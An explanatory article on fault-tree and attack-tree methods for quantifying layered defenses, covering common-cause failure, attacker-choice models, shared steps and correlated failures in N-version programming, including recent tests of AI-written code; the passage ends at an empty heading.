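# Attack trees and fault trees as ways to quantify layered defenses

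## What is a fault tree, and how does it put a number on layered defenses?

Fault tree analysis is a method for estimating how likely a system is to fail when its parts fail at random. An engineer puts the system failure at the top of a diagram, breaks it down into combinations of smaller failures, gives each failure at the bottom a probability, and combines these into a probability that the system fails. Attack trees, which security researchers adapted from fault trees in the 1990s, use the same kind of diagram to analyze an opponent who chooses what to do. People use both to judge layered defenses, in which several safeguards must all fail before harm occurs.

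Suppose a family has three smoke alarms of the same model, one in the kitchen, one on the landing and one in the bedroom, and any one of them is loud enough to wake everybody. Each alarm is a layer, so a fire at night catches the family asleep only if all three stay silent. If each alarm fails to sound in one fire out of ten, the quick estimate is that all three fail in one fire out of a thousand. That estimate may be right or may be off by a factor of ten or more, depending on what the three alarms have in common.

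### Building the tree

The top event is the outcome at the root of the tree, here "no alarm sounds during a fire at night". The analyst works downward from it. NASA's manual for the method, *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), recommends listing only the immediate causes of each event and leaving their causes for the next level down.

The immediate cause of the top event is that three alarms are silent at once. The analyst joins these three events with an AND gate, which needs all the events below it. Each silent alarm has two possible explanations in this simplified house, a dead battery or a faulty sensor. Either is enough, so they go under an OR gate, which needs at least one. The tree stops there. Engineers call an event that they do not break down any further a leaf, or a basic event, and every leaf gets a probability:

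- No alarm sounds during a fire at night (AND)
  - Kitchen alarm silent (OR)
    - dead battery: 0.04
    - faulty sensor: 0.0625
  - Landing alarm silent (OR)
    - dead battery: 0.04
    - faulty sensor: 0.0625
  - Bedroom alarm silent (OR)
    - dead battery: 0.04
    - faulty sensor: 0.0625

How far down to extend a fault tree depends mostly on the available data. The *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), the manual of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), advises going down to the level of component failures for which someone has records. A valve has more than a hundred parts, and an analyst could give each of them a leaf, but hardly anyone has failure data for individual valve parts, so the valve itself is usually the leaf.

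A fault tree covers one top event and only the faults that the analyst thought realistic. The omissions can matter more than the arithmetic. Stamatelatos and colleagues regard a top-event probability of one in a billion or lower as fictitious, because they think it generally means the analyst has missed likelier ways for the system to fail.

### From the leaves to the top event

Probabilities are combined from the bottom of the tree up. An AND gate multiplies the probabilities of its input events. An OR gate gives one minus the product of the probabilities that each input event does not happen. For a single alarm, the chance that the battery and sensor are both good is 0.96 × 0.9375 = 0.9, so the chance that the alarm stays silent is 0.1. The chance that all three alarms stay silent is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

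Both rules, in this simple form, assume independence: the failure of one layer does not change the chance that another fails. The general rule for an AND gate is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given that A has happened).

If layers A and B fail independently, P(B | A), the probability that B fails given that A has failed, equals P(B). If B always fails when A fails, P(B | A) is 1, so the probability of losing both is P(A) and the second layer adds nothing. For real layers, P(B | A) is between P(B) and 1, and nearly all the difficulty in quantifying layered defenses is in estimating it.

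Most fault tree software first lists the minimal cut sets, the smallest sets of leaves that together cause the top event, instead of working up the tree gate by gate. The house has eight of them, because each of the three alarms can be out for either of two reasons. One is "kitchen battery, landing battery, bedroom sensor". Adding a fourth failure to that set would still leave the family asleep, but the set would no longer be minimal. Budde, Kolb and Stoelinga point out in *Attack Trees vs. Fault Trees* that an extra failure never prevents the top event in an ordinary fault tree, so the minimal cut sets account for every way the top event can occur.

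To get a number, the software multiplies the leaf probabilities within each minimal cut set and adds up the results. For the house this gives 0.00108, a little above the exact answer of 0.001, because the sum counts overlapping cases more than once. Stamatelatos and colleagues put the error at no more than about 10% when the leaf probabilities are below 0.1.

The list is useful even without the numbers, because the shortest cut sets are the weak points. Suppose the family gets rid of the batteries and wires all three alarms to one household circuit, which is dead in 4 fires out of 100. Each alarm still fails one time in ten, but "circuit dead" now sits under all three OR gates, so it is a minimal cut set by itself. The probability that no alarm sounds becomes 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.0625³, which is about 0.0402, or 1 in 25. Somebody who tested the alarms one at a time and multiplied the failure rates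 would still report 1 in 1,000.

A standard teaching example, a pressure tank that can burst, has the same weakness. Stamatelatos and colleagues find five minimal cut sets for it and assign them illustrative probabilities. Three are pairs of failures, which together contribute less than 0.1% of the total. A rupture of the tank through its own defects contributes 14%. The remaining 86% comes from one relay, whose failure alone can burst the tank. Students who work the example in workshops often miss the relay because they skip a level, jumping straight from "tank ruptures" to the pressure switch. Stamatelatos and colleagues conclude that AND gates should be as close to the top of the tree as possible so that no single event can bring the system down, which is more or less what it means to have layers.

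### Where the leaf numbers come from

A leaf probability usually starts as a failure rate, written λ, in failures per hour. If the rate is constant, the chance that a part fails within t hours is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. The space shuttle data that Stamatelatos and colleagues reproduce include a burst disk, a thin plate that gives way to relieve excess pressure. Its failure rate for external leakage is 2.55 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, so the probability of a leak over 217.5 hours of exposure is about 0.0055, or 1 in 180.

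The same entry lists zero failures of that disk. Analysts assembled the shuttle's rates from historical data and expert opinion, and they gave this one an error factor of 15, which means the true rate could plausibly be fifteen times higher or lower than the median estimate. So even in mature engineering, the numbers on the leaves can be uncertain. Stamatelatos and colleagues rank the same component's record on real missions as the best source for these numbers, followed by the record of a similar component, then laboratory life tests and the supplier's own data, and finally general reliability handbooks.

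Records like these justify treating failure as random, only in the sense that its timing is unrelated to when the part is needed. Suppose a fire service tests 1,000 alarms of the family's model in ordinary homes and finds that 100 are silent. Each silent alarm has a physical cause, such as dust, corrosion, or a weak solder joint, but that cause has nothing to do with whether a kitchen is about to catch fire or with what anybody wants. If the next 1,000 homes are like the first, about 100 of their alarms will also be silent, so 0.1 is a sensible forecast of the probability that any one of them will fail.

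A constant failure rate also requires that the parts are not aging and that testing before use has weeded out the defective ones. Where parts do wear out, and enough data exist, analysts replace the constant rate with a distribution that allows for wear. Engineers can check all of this because machine parts fail often enough, and in large enough numbers, to supply the data. Budde and colleagues say this is why probability questions are typical of fault trees, whereas the probabilities of attack steps are very hard to know.

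Human errors are harder to model than part failures. A fault tree can include a technician forgetting to reopen a valve after a test, because that is one specific omission. Analysts generally leave out wrong actions that people take on their own initiative, even well-intentioned ones. Stamatelatos and colleagues explain that it is difficult to define the range of things a person might do, let alone assign them a probability.

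### From missiles to reactors

In a slide history, Ericson (1999) says H. Watson of Bell Labs developed fault trees with A. Mearns around 1961 to evaluate the launch control system of the Minuteman, the US Air Force's nuclear missile. Boeing, which later used fault trees on the Minuteman itself, gives the year as 1962.

NASA was slower to adopt fault tree analysis. A calculation early in the Apollo program gave an unacceptably low probability of getting astronauts to the moon and back. The agency responded by dropping such calculations and relying on qualitative reviews, and it returned to quantitative risk analysis only after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

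The nuclear industry did more to make the method standard. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400) estimated the risk of accidents at US commercial reactors when the plants had run for too few years to check its predictions. The University of Idaho's *Fault trees*, a textbook chapter, credits that study with formalizing fault trees as part of a risk assessment. Engineers now use the term probabilistic risk assessment for the wider practice of estimating accident probabilities with fault trees and related models, which the industry began to adopt after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The NRC's 1981 handbook grew out of a course that had trained more than 200 of its staff and contractors since 1975. Its first author, William Vesely, was also the lead author of the NASA handbook two decades later.

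### Common-cause failure

The shared circuit in the rewired house was easy to put in the tree because the family knew about it. Other shared causes of failure do not appear on any wiring diagram. Three alarms of the same model may all contain sensors from the same faulty batch, or one careless painter may have covered all three. NASA's engineers have found groups of check valves that were installed backwards and went unnoticed because nobody tested them after installation. When one cause disables several layers at once, engineers call it a common-cause failure. They usually reserve the term for causes that the tree does not already contain as separate leaves.

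Multiplication ignores such causes, and reliability engineers have a standard correction for it. The commonest version is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures comes from causes that take out the whole group, and that the rest are independent. For the smoke alarms, let β be 0.1. Each alarm still fails one time in ten, but that 0.1 now splits into 0.09 for its private troubles and 0.01 for shared ones. The probability that all three are silent is

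0.09³ + 0.01 = 0.0107, or about 1 in 93.

A small amount of sharing has made the defense more than ten times worse. It also changes what another layer is worth:

| Alarms | All silent, if independent | All silent, if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 55 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 93 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 99 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |

Adding more alarms can't lower the chance that they all fail below 1 in 100, because the shared causes alone are that likely. With three alarms, reducing β to 0.01 lowers that chance to about 1 in 508.

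Stamatelatos and colleagues work through a design problem of this kind. A container has to bring samples back to Earth, and its seal may fail no more than once in ten million times. One O-ring fails once in a thousand. Three O-rings, if independent, fail together once in a billion, which is well within the requirement. With β at 0.1, the figure is one in ten thousand, a thousand times worse than the requirement allows. The designers then switch to seals of different types in different positions, because cold or a stray fiber is less likely to defeat all of them, and they assume this lowers β to 0.01. They also add a tape to keep out dust. The seal now fails once in a million times, still ten times too often. The example is an illustration, and no test data support the drop in β, but it does show that the effort has to go into reducing shared causes of failure, since adding a fourth O-ring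 of the original kind would not have helped.

For nuclear plants, the fractions come from US plants' failure reports, which staff at Idaho National Laboratory search for events in which several components failed together. They enter these events in a database for the NRC. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang et al., 2026) describes the current practice, which uses a finer version of the beta factor: for each type of component, the share of failure events that disable exactly two, exactly three or more members of a group. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, the share for two pumps together is about 1.1%, and it rises to about 3.5% among failures with environmental causes, such as heat, debris or vibration. The 10% for the smoke alarms looks high by comparison, although few families maintain their alarms the way a power plant maintains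 its pumps. The NRC has also warned that modeling uncertainties may in some cases exaggerate the potential for common-cause failure.

Common-cause events are also becoming rarer. Ma and colleagues report 164 at US plants from 1997 to 2001 and 13 from 2017 to 2020. Events in which the shared cause disabled every component in the group fell from 25 to 2. The decline is good for the plants, but it leaves statisticians with less data for their estimates, and they may need a new method.

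A common-cause fraction treats the shared cause as accidental, however analysts estimate the fraction. Ma and colleagues sort the causes into five groups: component, design, environment, human and other. The human group contains accidental actions, poor maintenance, and procedures that were inadequate or that staff did not follow, but none of the groups includes sabotage. In the smoke alarm example, a β of 0.1 means that when one alarm is out of order, there is one chance in ten that the cause also affects the others. This is reasonable for an accidental fire, such as one that starts in a toaster. But an arsonist who knew that all three alarms were on one circuit would cut the circuit first, and the figure of 4 in 100 would then have no bearing on whether the family woke up.

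## What does an attack tree calculate that a fault tree does not?

An arsonist who cuts the circuit first has chosen one of several ways to keep the family asleep. An attack tree is a diagram of those ways. It breaks the attacker's goal down into steps, using the same AND and OR gates as a fault tree. The analyst gives each step a cost, a difficulty or a chance of success, then works out the cheapest attack, the quickest, the one that takes the least skill, or the one most likely to succeed. Most of these questions don't apply to a fault tree, because a fault such as a flat battery happens without anyone spending money or using skill to cause it.

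### From threat logic trees to a formal definition

Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer (2014), in *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling*, survey more than 30 methods of this kind and trace them to Weiss, who introduced "threat logic trees" in 1991. Weiss's first tree has "obtain administrator privileges" on a UNIX computer at the top. An attacker can get to the system console or get the administrator's password, for example by looking over the administrator's shoulder or by guessing it. Guessing requires both a copy of the password file and a weak password. Weiss also described the basic calculation, in which the analyst puts values on the leaves and combines them gate by gate up to the root.

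Salter, Saydjari and colleagues introduced the name "attack tree" in *Toward a Secure System Engineering Methodology* (1998). They described adversaries by their resources, access and tolerance for risk, and argued that defenders need countermeasures only against attacks that fit the adversary's means and objectives. Bruce Schneier, a co-author, then popularized the method in a magazine article, *Attack Trees* (1999).

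Schneier's main example is a safe. A burglar can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or have it installed badly. Schneier first marks every leaf as possible or impossible, which leaves cutting the safe open and bribing the owner for the combination. He then prices the leaves. The cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe. A better salary for the person who knows the combination might raise the bribe to $80,000, but the cost of the attack would rise only to $60,000, because the burglar could have the person threatened for that amount. The prices are invented, but the example shows that a countermeasure against one attack can raise the burglar's cost only to the price of the next-cheapest attack.

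The same attack tree gives different results for different attackers. An analyst worried about organized crime has to include expensive attacks and people willing to go to jail, while one worried about bored graduate students can usually leave out bribery and blackmail.

Schneier did not define his trees formally, and other researchers criticized the ambiguity (Mantel and Probst 2019). *Foundations of Attack Trees* (Mauw and Oostdijk 2005) defines an attack as a collection of leaves that together reach the goal, and the meaning of a tree as the set of attacks it contains. Its example, a tree of ways to get a free lunch, contains six attacks, one of which is to order a meal and climb out through the bathroom window. Under this definition, two trees that look different but contain the same attacks are equivalent, and any calculation should give the same result for both. Kordy and colleagues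 note that not everyone in the field accepts this definition, or even the name "attack tree".

When an attack tree is treated as a set of attacks, the smallest sets of steps that reach the attacker's goal are equivalent to a fault tree's minimal cut sets. Budde and colleagues show that attack trees and fault trees with only AND and OR gates are mathematically equivalent, both in how analysts build them and in which sets of leaves trigger the top event. The two methods differ once analysts assign numbers to the leaves.

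### Cost, time, skill and probability on one tree

Suppose a thief wants documents from a safe in a locked office, so the two layers are the office door and the safe. The thief must get through the door, then either pick the safe's lock or find the combination written down in the room. The tree therefore has an AND gate at the top, with "enter office" on one side and an OR gate for the two ways to open the safe on the other. The values below are made up.

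| Attribute | OR gate | AND gate | Enter office | Pick the lock | Find the combination | Top event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible without special equipment? | yes if any is | yes if all are | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Cost | smallest | sum | $2,000 | $5,000 | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Time, for one thief | smallest | sum | 10 min | 60 min | 20 min | 30 min |
| Skill, from 1 to 10 | smallest | largest | 3 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
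| Chance of success | largest | product | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.35 |

At the OR gate, the thief takes whichever option is better on the attribute being calculated. At the AND gate, the thief must complete both steps, so their costs add up. The skill required is only that of the harder step, since somebody who can manage it can also manage the easier one.

The time an attack takes depends on how its steps overlap. Budde and colleagues give the example of an intruder who has to deactivate an alarm and silence a dog. One person needs the sum of the two times, but two people working at once need only the longer one. In a fault tree, the parts are normally in use and wearing out at the same time, so a redundant group fails when its last part fails. Some attack trees therefore add a gate, the sequential AND, for steps that must happen in a fixed order.

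The values in the last column do not all belong to the same attack. The cheapest and quickest attack, which also needs the least skill, involves finding the combination and succeeds with a probability of only 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The attack with a 0.35 chance of success involves picking the lock and costs $7,000. No attack on this tree costs $3,000 and succeeds 35% of the time. To compare attacks on two attributes at once, an analyst needs the Pareto front, the set of attacks that no other attack beats on one attribute without being worse on the other. Both attacks here are on it. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) shows how to calculate a whole Pareto front from the leaves upward, in the same way as a single cost.

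All the rules in the table have one algebraic property in common, which Mauw and Oostdijk require of any attribute that an analyst wants to calculate gate by gate. The analyst must get the same answer by listing the complete attacks and comparing them. For cost, the gate-by-gate route gives 2,000 + min(5,000, 1,000) = 3,000. The complete attacks cost 7,000 and 3,000, and the smaller is again 3,000. In general terms, the AND rule has to distribute over the OR rule, as in

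a + min(b, c) = min(a + b, a + c).

Mauw and Oostdijk's counterexample is the cost of defending against every attack. Suppose a better office door costs the defender $3,000 and blocking each of the two routes into the safe costs $2,000. Calculated gate by gate, the cheapest defense is the door at $3,000, since blocking both routes costs $4,000. Calculated attack by attack, the cheapest block against each of the two attacks costs $2,000, for a total of $4,000. The two results differ, so this attribute fails the test. The gate-by-gate figure is the useful one here because a single good door stops both attacks.

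### Three ways to read an OR gate

The two kinds of tree differ most visibly in the probability row. Budde and colleagues calculate the probability of one small tree's top event twice, getting 0.35 when they treat it as an attack tree and 0.455 when they treat it as a fault tree. The office tree's leaf values of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 reproduce both figures. At the OR gate, an attack tree conventionally takes the larger of the two probabilities, so the result is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. A fault tree takes the probability that at least one of the two events happens, which is 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65, so the result is 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.455.

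Neither figure is a mistake, since they rest on different assumptions about what goes on at the OR gate:

| What happens at the OR gate | Value of the OR gate | Top event |
|---|---|---|
| The thief tries only the better option | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| The thief tries both options | 0.65 | 0.455 |
| Chance picks one option, each equally likely | 0.4 | 0.28 |

Kordy and colleagues credit Yager (2005) with distinguishing an attacker who tries every option from one who picks the best. Yager thought that in most situations an attacker could not realistically keep trying until something worked, and proposed using the highest success probability among the options instead. Budde and colleagues add that an attacker who has to pay for each attempt may choose only the most promising one.

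Sometimes chance determines which step the attacker must complete. Suppose the office has two safes, and a clerk tosses a coin to decide which one will hold the documents. The thief can open one safe with probability 0.5 and the other with probability 0.3, so their chance of opening the right one is the average, 0.4. In *The Attacker Does not Always Hold the Initiative*, Horne, Mauw and Tiu argue that attack trees should mark such choices separately from those the attacker makes. If an active defender makes the choice instead and uses the harder safe, the thief's overall chance is only 0.21.

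The attack tree gives a lower number than the fault tree, even though it models an intelligent opponent. Its maximum allows the thief one attempt at the safe, whereas the fault-tree formula counts every option as if the thief tried them all. Allowing one attempt is reasonable if a failure sets off an alarm, but it is a poor assumption if failures go unnoticed, and it gets worse as the number of options grows. With ten independent routes that each work one time in ten, the maximum is still 0.1, but an attacker who can try all ten succeeds with a probability of 0.65. The leaf values also differ in meaning, since 0.5 in a fault tree is the chance that something happens, while in an attack tree it is a conditional success probability, the chance that a step works if somebody attempts it.

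The choice of reading also affects which defenses look worthwhile. Suppose the office staff become more careful with their notes, and the chance of finding the combination falls from 0.3 to 0.1. If the thief tries both routes, the probability of the top event falls from 0.455 to 0.385. If the thief only ever picks the lock, it stays at 0.35. Schneier makes the same point about PGP, a program for encrypting e-mail. An attacker could record the victim's keystrokes more easily than break the encryption, so using 2,048-bit keys instead of 1,024-bit keys, a choice people worried about, did not make the easiest attack harder.

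Total probability also fails the requirement that cost and skill satisfy. The two complete attacks on the office succeed with probabilities 0.35 and 0.21. Treating them as independent gives a total of 0.35 + 0.21 − 0.35 × 0.21 = 0.4865, which is too high because both attacks require getting through the same door. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues point out that an analyst can still calculate the correct total, 0.455, from the leaves upward if each leaf appears only once in the tree.

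### When an attack is not worth the trouble

So far the thief attacks regardless, and the tree shows how. Buldas, Laud and colleagues (2006), in *Rational Choice of Security Measures via Multi-Parameter Attack Trees*, also ask whether a rational attacker would bother. They assume that attackers choose the most profitable attack and stay at home if none makes a profit. Profit depends on the attacker's gain if the attack succeeds, its cost, its success probability p, and the penalties the attacker can expect if caught. These penalties may differ between successful and failed attacks, so the formula is

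outcome = −cost + p × (gain − expected penalty after success) − (1 − p) × expected penalty after failure.

In one of their examples the gain is $150,000, the cost is $14,000 and p is 0.1. A successful attacker has a 1% chance of getting caught and losing $200,000, which makes an expected penalty of $2,000. A failed attacker has a 10% chance of losing $10,000, or $1,000 on average. The outcome is

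−14,000 + 0.1 × (150,000 − 2,000) − 0.9 × 1,000 = −$100.

The attack loses money on average, so the model classifies it as unlikely. But if the success probability were 10.1% instead of 10%, the attack would make a small profit and the model would classify it as a threat.

In an attack tree, the analyst gives each leaf a cost, a success probability and two expected penalties. At an AND gate the costs add up and the probabilities multiply. At an OR gate the attacker takes the option with the highest expected outcome. Buldas and colleagues apply this to a software company that fears a competitor will steal its code and release the product first, a gain they value at $6 million. They simplified the case from an analysis of a real company and changed all the figures. The competitor can bribe a programmer, hire a hacker or hire a robber, and then has to spend about $1 million turning the code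 into a product. Robbery is the best way to get the code. The whole plan has about a 0.4 probability of success and an expected outcome of +$319,000, so the company should expect an attack.

One security firm sells physical protection for $2 million, which halves the chance that a robber breaks in and gets the code. This lowers the competitor's outcome to −$896,000, so the attack is no longer profitable. Another firm sells detection measures for $1 million, which double the penalties a robber can expect. The competitor's outcome is then +$219,000, so the attack is still profitable. In this model, a measure counts only if it makes an attack unprofitable, so the company should buy the more expensive package, and the cheaper one would be a waste of money.

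Buldas and colleagues admit that none of their leaf values come from rigorous studies, but argue that rough bounds are often enough to tell which option at an OR gate is the most profitable. That seems right for comparing robbery with bribery, where the outcomes are more than $3 million apart, but less convincing for the sign of the final result. If the prize were worth $5 million instead of $6 million, the competitor's outcome would be about −$86,000, and the company would need no new protection. The model also expresses every motive in money, and Buldas and colleagues concede that it fits some attacks poorly, especially terrorism.

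Jürgenson and Willemson (2008), in *Computing Exact Outcomes of Multi-Parameter Attack Trees*, found problems in the earlier calculation. One is that it assumes the attacker picks exactly one option at each OR gate, even when trying two would be more profitable. In their example, a goal requires step C and either step A or step B. Each step succeeds with a probability of 0.8 and costs 1,100 including expected penalties, and the prize is 10,000. An attacker who tries A and C succeeds with a probability of 0.64 and expects to make 4,200. An attacker who tries all three steps succeeds with a probability of 0.768 and expects to make 4,380. The backup adds 1,280 to the expected prize and costs 1,100, so it is worth having, but it would not be if it cost 1,400. Their method calculates whether the attacker should try one option or several, so the analyst no longer has to choose between the maximum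 and the total beforehand. This is probably the most sensible treatment of the OR gate for attackers who can make several attempts, if the analyst has the necessary numbers. It still assumes that the attacker chooses all the steps in advance, when a real one might give up after an early failure.

They also show that the 2006 rules can give different answers for two equivalent trees. Suppose the prize is 10,000, and the attacker needs either A, or both B and C. A works with a probability of 0.2 and costs 1,500, again including penalties. B works with a probability of 0.5 and costs 1,500, and C with a probability of 0.4 and costs 1,000. Attempting A earns 500 on average, and attempting B and C loses 500, so the attacker chooses A and the attack pays. The same set of attacks can also be drawn as "A or B" and "A or C", with both gates required. The 2006 rules compare the options at each gate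 as if either one would win the whole prize, so B beats A at one gate and C beats A at the other. The attacker ends up with B and C, which lose 500 on average, and the attack seems not to pay.

Jürgenson and Willemson avoid the problem by evaluating complete sets of steps, which gives the same answer however the analyst draws the tree. This takes a lot of computing time, because a tree with 20 leaves allows about a million combinations. They stopped at 27 leaves in their tests on randomly generated trees because larger ones took too long.

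### Steps that appear twice

In the redrawn tree, step A appears under two gates. This is common in real systems, and it makes even the simple cost calculation fail. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues use a tree with an AND gate over two OR gates, "a or b" and "b or c", which can be read as a defense with two layers. Step a defeats only the outer layer and step c only the inner one, but step b, perhaps a stolen master key, defeats both. Let a cost 3, b cost 2 and c cost 4.

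In the bottom-up calculation, the cheapest way through both the outer and the inner layer is b, which costs 2. The AND gate adds the cost for each layer to get 4. But the thief buys the key only once, so the cheapest attack costs 2. The method calculates the cost at each gate separately, so it counts the key twice and makes the defense look twice as expensive to break as it is.

The gate-by-gate calculation gets probabilities wrong in the same way. If the thief tries all three steps, and they succeed with probabilities of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.6, the calculation gives 0.145 for the outer layer, 0.62 for the inner one and 0.09 for both. The correct figure for both is 0.107, because whenever the key works, it works on both layers. Shared events, such as the single circuit behind three smoke alarms, cause the same problem in fault trees. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues describe it as a classical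 result in fault tree analysis that attack tree researchers rediscovered.

The repair also came from fault trees. It is to convert the tree into a binary decision diagram, which is a chart of yes-or-no questions, each about one step. For the two-layer defense, the diagram starts with b:

- Does the thief use the key? If yes, both layers are open, and the cost is 2.
- If no, does the thief do a? If no, the attack fails, which the calculation treats as an infinite cost.
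- If yes, does the thief do c? If no, the attack fails. If yes, it succeeds, at a cost of 3 + 4 = 7.

Each step comes up at most once on any route through the diagram, so nothing is counted twice. The analyst works backward from the ends. The value of each question is the smaller of the "no" branch's value and the "yes" branch's value plus the cost of the step. For the first question that is min(7, 2) = 2, which is correct. To find the most likely attack, the analyst multiplies instead of adding and takes the larger number, which gives max(0.1 × 0.6, 0.05) = 0.06. The most likely attack therefore uses a and c, and the cheapest uses the key. To find the total probability, the analyst weights the "yes" branch of each question by the chance that the step succeeds and the "no" branch by the chance that it fails, then adds them, which gives 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.107.

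Some attributes don't need the repair. The skill an attack requires is the skill its hardest step requires, so counting a step twice doesn't change the result. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that the simple calculation remains correct for minimum skill, and for minimum time when all the steps run in parallel. It fails for cost, for probability, and for time when the steps run one after another.

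Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that finding the smallest successful attack in a tree with shared steps is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large tree. The decision diagram can grow exponentially with the number of steps, and its size depends on the order in which the diagram checks the steps. In practice the diagrams are often small, and an analyst can save more time by solving separately any part of the tree that shares no steps with the rest. In 2022 the same researchers had no efficient general method for trees that combine shared steps with steps in a fixed order, and they left that problem open.

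## Why does multiplying layer failure rates mislead when an attacker picks the path?

A decision diagram corrects the arithmetic when one step defeats two layers, but the result still depends on the leaf probabilities, which are usually averages over easy and hard cases. Multiplying two averages underestimates the chance that both layers fail if they are weak on the same cases. The error is much larger if an attacker can choose the case.

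Suppose a company runs incoming e-mail through two scanners in a row, and a malicious attachment does harm only if both scanners miss it. Attachments come in three types, and each type is a different path through the two layers. These are made-up figures:

| Type of attachment | Share of malicious mail | Scanner 1 misses | Scanner 2 misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain file | 90% | 2% | 2% | 0.04% |
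| Archive | 9% | 20% | 30% | 6% |
| Password-protected archive | 1% | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| Average over all malicious mail | | 4.5% | 5.3% | 1.3% |

Neither scanner can look inside a password-protected archive, so both do badly on it. The last column is the product of the two miss rates for each type, which assumes the scanners miss independently within a type.

### Three numbers from one table

An analyst who assumes independence, as in ordinary fault tree practice, multiplies the average miss rates of the two scanners:

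0.045 × 0.053 = 0.0024, or 0.24%.

This is the product of the averages. The company could also send a representative sample of malicious mail through both scanners together and count what comes out at the other end. It would find

0.9 × 0.0004 + 0.09 × 0.06 + 0.01 × 0.72 = 0.013, or 1.3%.

This figure, the average of the products, is the right forecast for senders who don't adapt, such as an old worm that keeps mailing copies in the usual mix. Password-protected archives make up 1% of the malicious mail but more than half of what gets through.

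A sender who knows the scanners' weaknesses uses a password-protected archive every time and succeeds 72% of the time, which is the largest product of failure rates on any path. An attack tree's OR gate takes this maximum when the attacker picks the option, and the average of the products when chance picks it.

In general, let P(x) be the frequency of path x, and let a(x) and b(x) be the two layers' miss rates on it. Then:

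- product of the averages = [Σ P(x) a(x)] × [Σ P(x) b(x)]
- average of the products = Σ P(x) a(x) b(x)
- largest product = the maximum of a(x) b(x) over all x

If a and b are the probabilities that two layers miss a given attack, the average of ab across attacks equals the product of the two averages plus the covariance of a and b. The covariance is positive if the layers tend to miss the same attacks, zero if their misses are unrelated, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses.

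Correlation raises the share of malicious mail that gets through from 0.24% to 1.3%, a factor of about 5, and the attacker's choice of path raises it from 1.3% to 72%, a factor of about 56. Correlation also makes the choice more valuable. If the second scanner missed 5.3% of every type, the scanners' failures would be uncorrelated, and random malicious mail would get through 0.24% of the time, as the analyst calculated. A sender who chose password-protected archives would still succeed 0.9 × 0.053 = 4.8% of the time, 20 times the analyst's figure but far below 72%.

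A beta factor estimated from past failures could raise the analyst's figure to 1.3%, but not to 72%, because past failures reflect the paths that people happened to use. How often people use each path can also change. If attackers learn that password-protected archives tend to get through, and these archives rise from 1% of malicious mail to 20%, the share of malicious mail that gets past both scanners rises from 1.3% to about 15%, even though neither scanner has changed.

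### Twenty-seven programs for one missile interceptor

The best-known evidence that separately built layers share weaknesses comes from software. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program from one specification, and a computer runs the versions and takes a majority vote. Reliability calculations for this method relied on the assumption that separately written versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

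Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a reference program.

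Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times. But this happened 1,255 times, and on two of the tests eight programs failed together.

One pair of programs shows all three quantities in real data. Version 3, from Virginia, failed 2,297 of the million tests, and version 20, from Irvine, failed 936. Multiplying the two rates gives about two tests (0.0002%) on which both should fail, but both failed on 325 (about 0.03%). If the two programs were security layers, random inputs would get past both at that higher rate. However, software that fails on an input generally fails on it every time, so an attacker who knew one of those 325 inputs would get past both layers whenever they liked.

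The shared mistakes were mostly subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding errors. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson do not blame the specification for either mistake. When they asked the students which parts of the problem had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

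The experiment covered one small program written by students, and Knight and Leveson say the result may not extend to other programs. Some proponents of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had made inaccurate statements about their work. But the finding has held up. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave AI coding agents the same specification and tested the 48 programs that passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Ron et al. trace many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

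Correlated failures made the extra versions less useful, but they still helped. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that majority votes among three of the 1986 programs were on average about ten times as reliable as a single program, although some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs. In the 2026 experiment, voting among three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs that 12 AI models wrote for 224 problems. Voting among five programs achieved only 44% of the improvement that independent failures would allow, and less than 30% when the same model had written all five.

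### Why working separately is not enough

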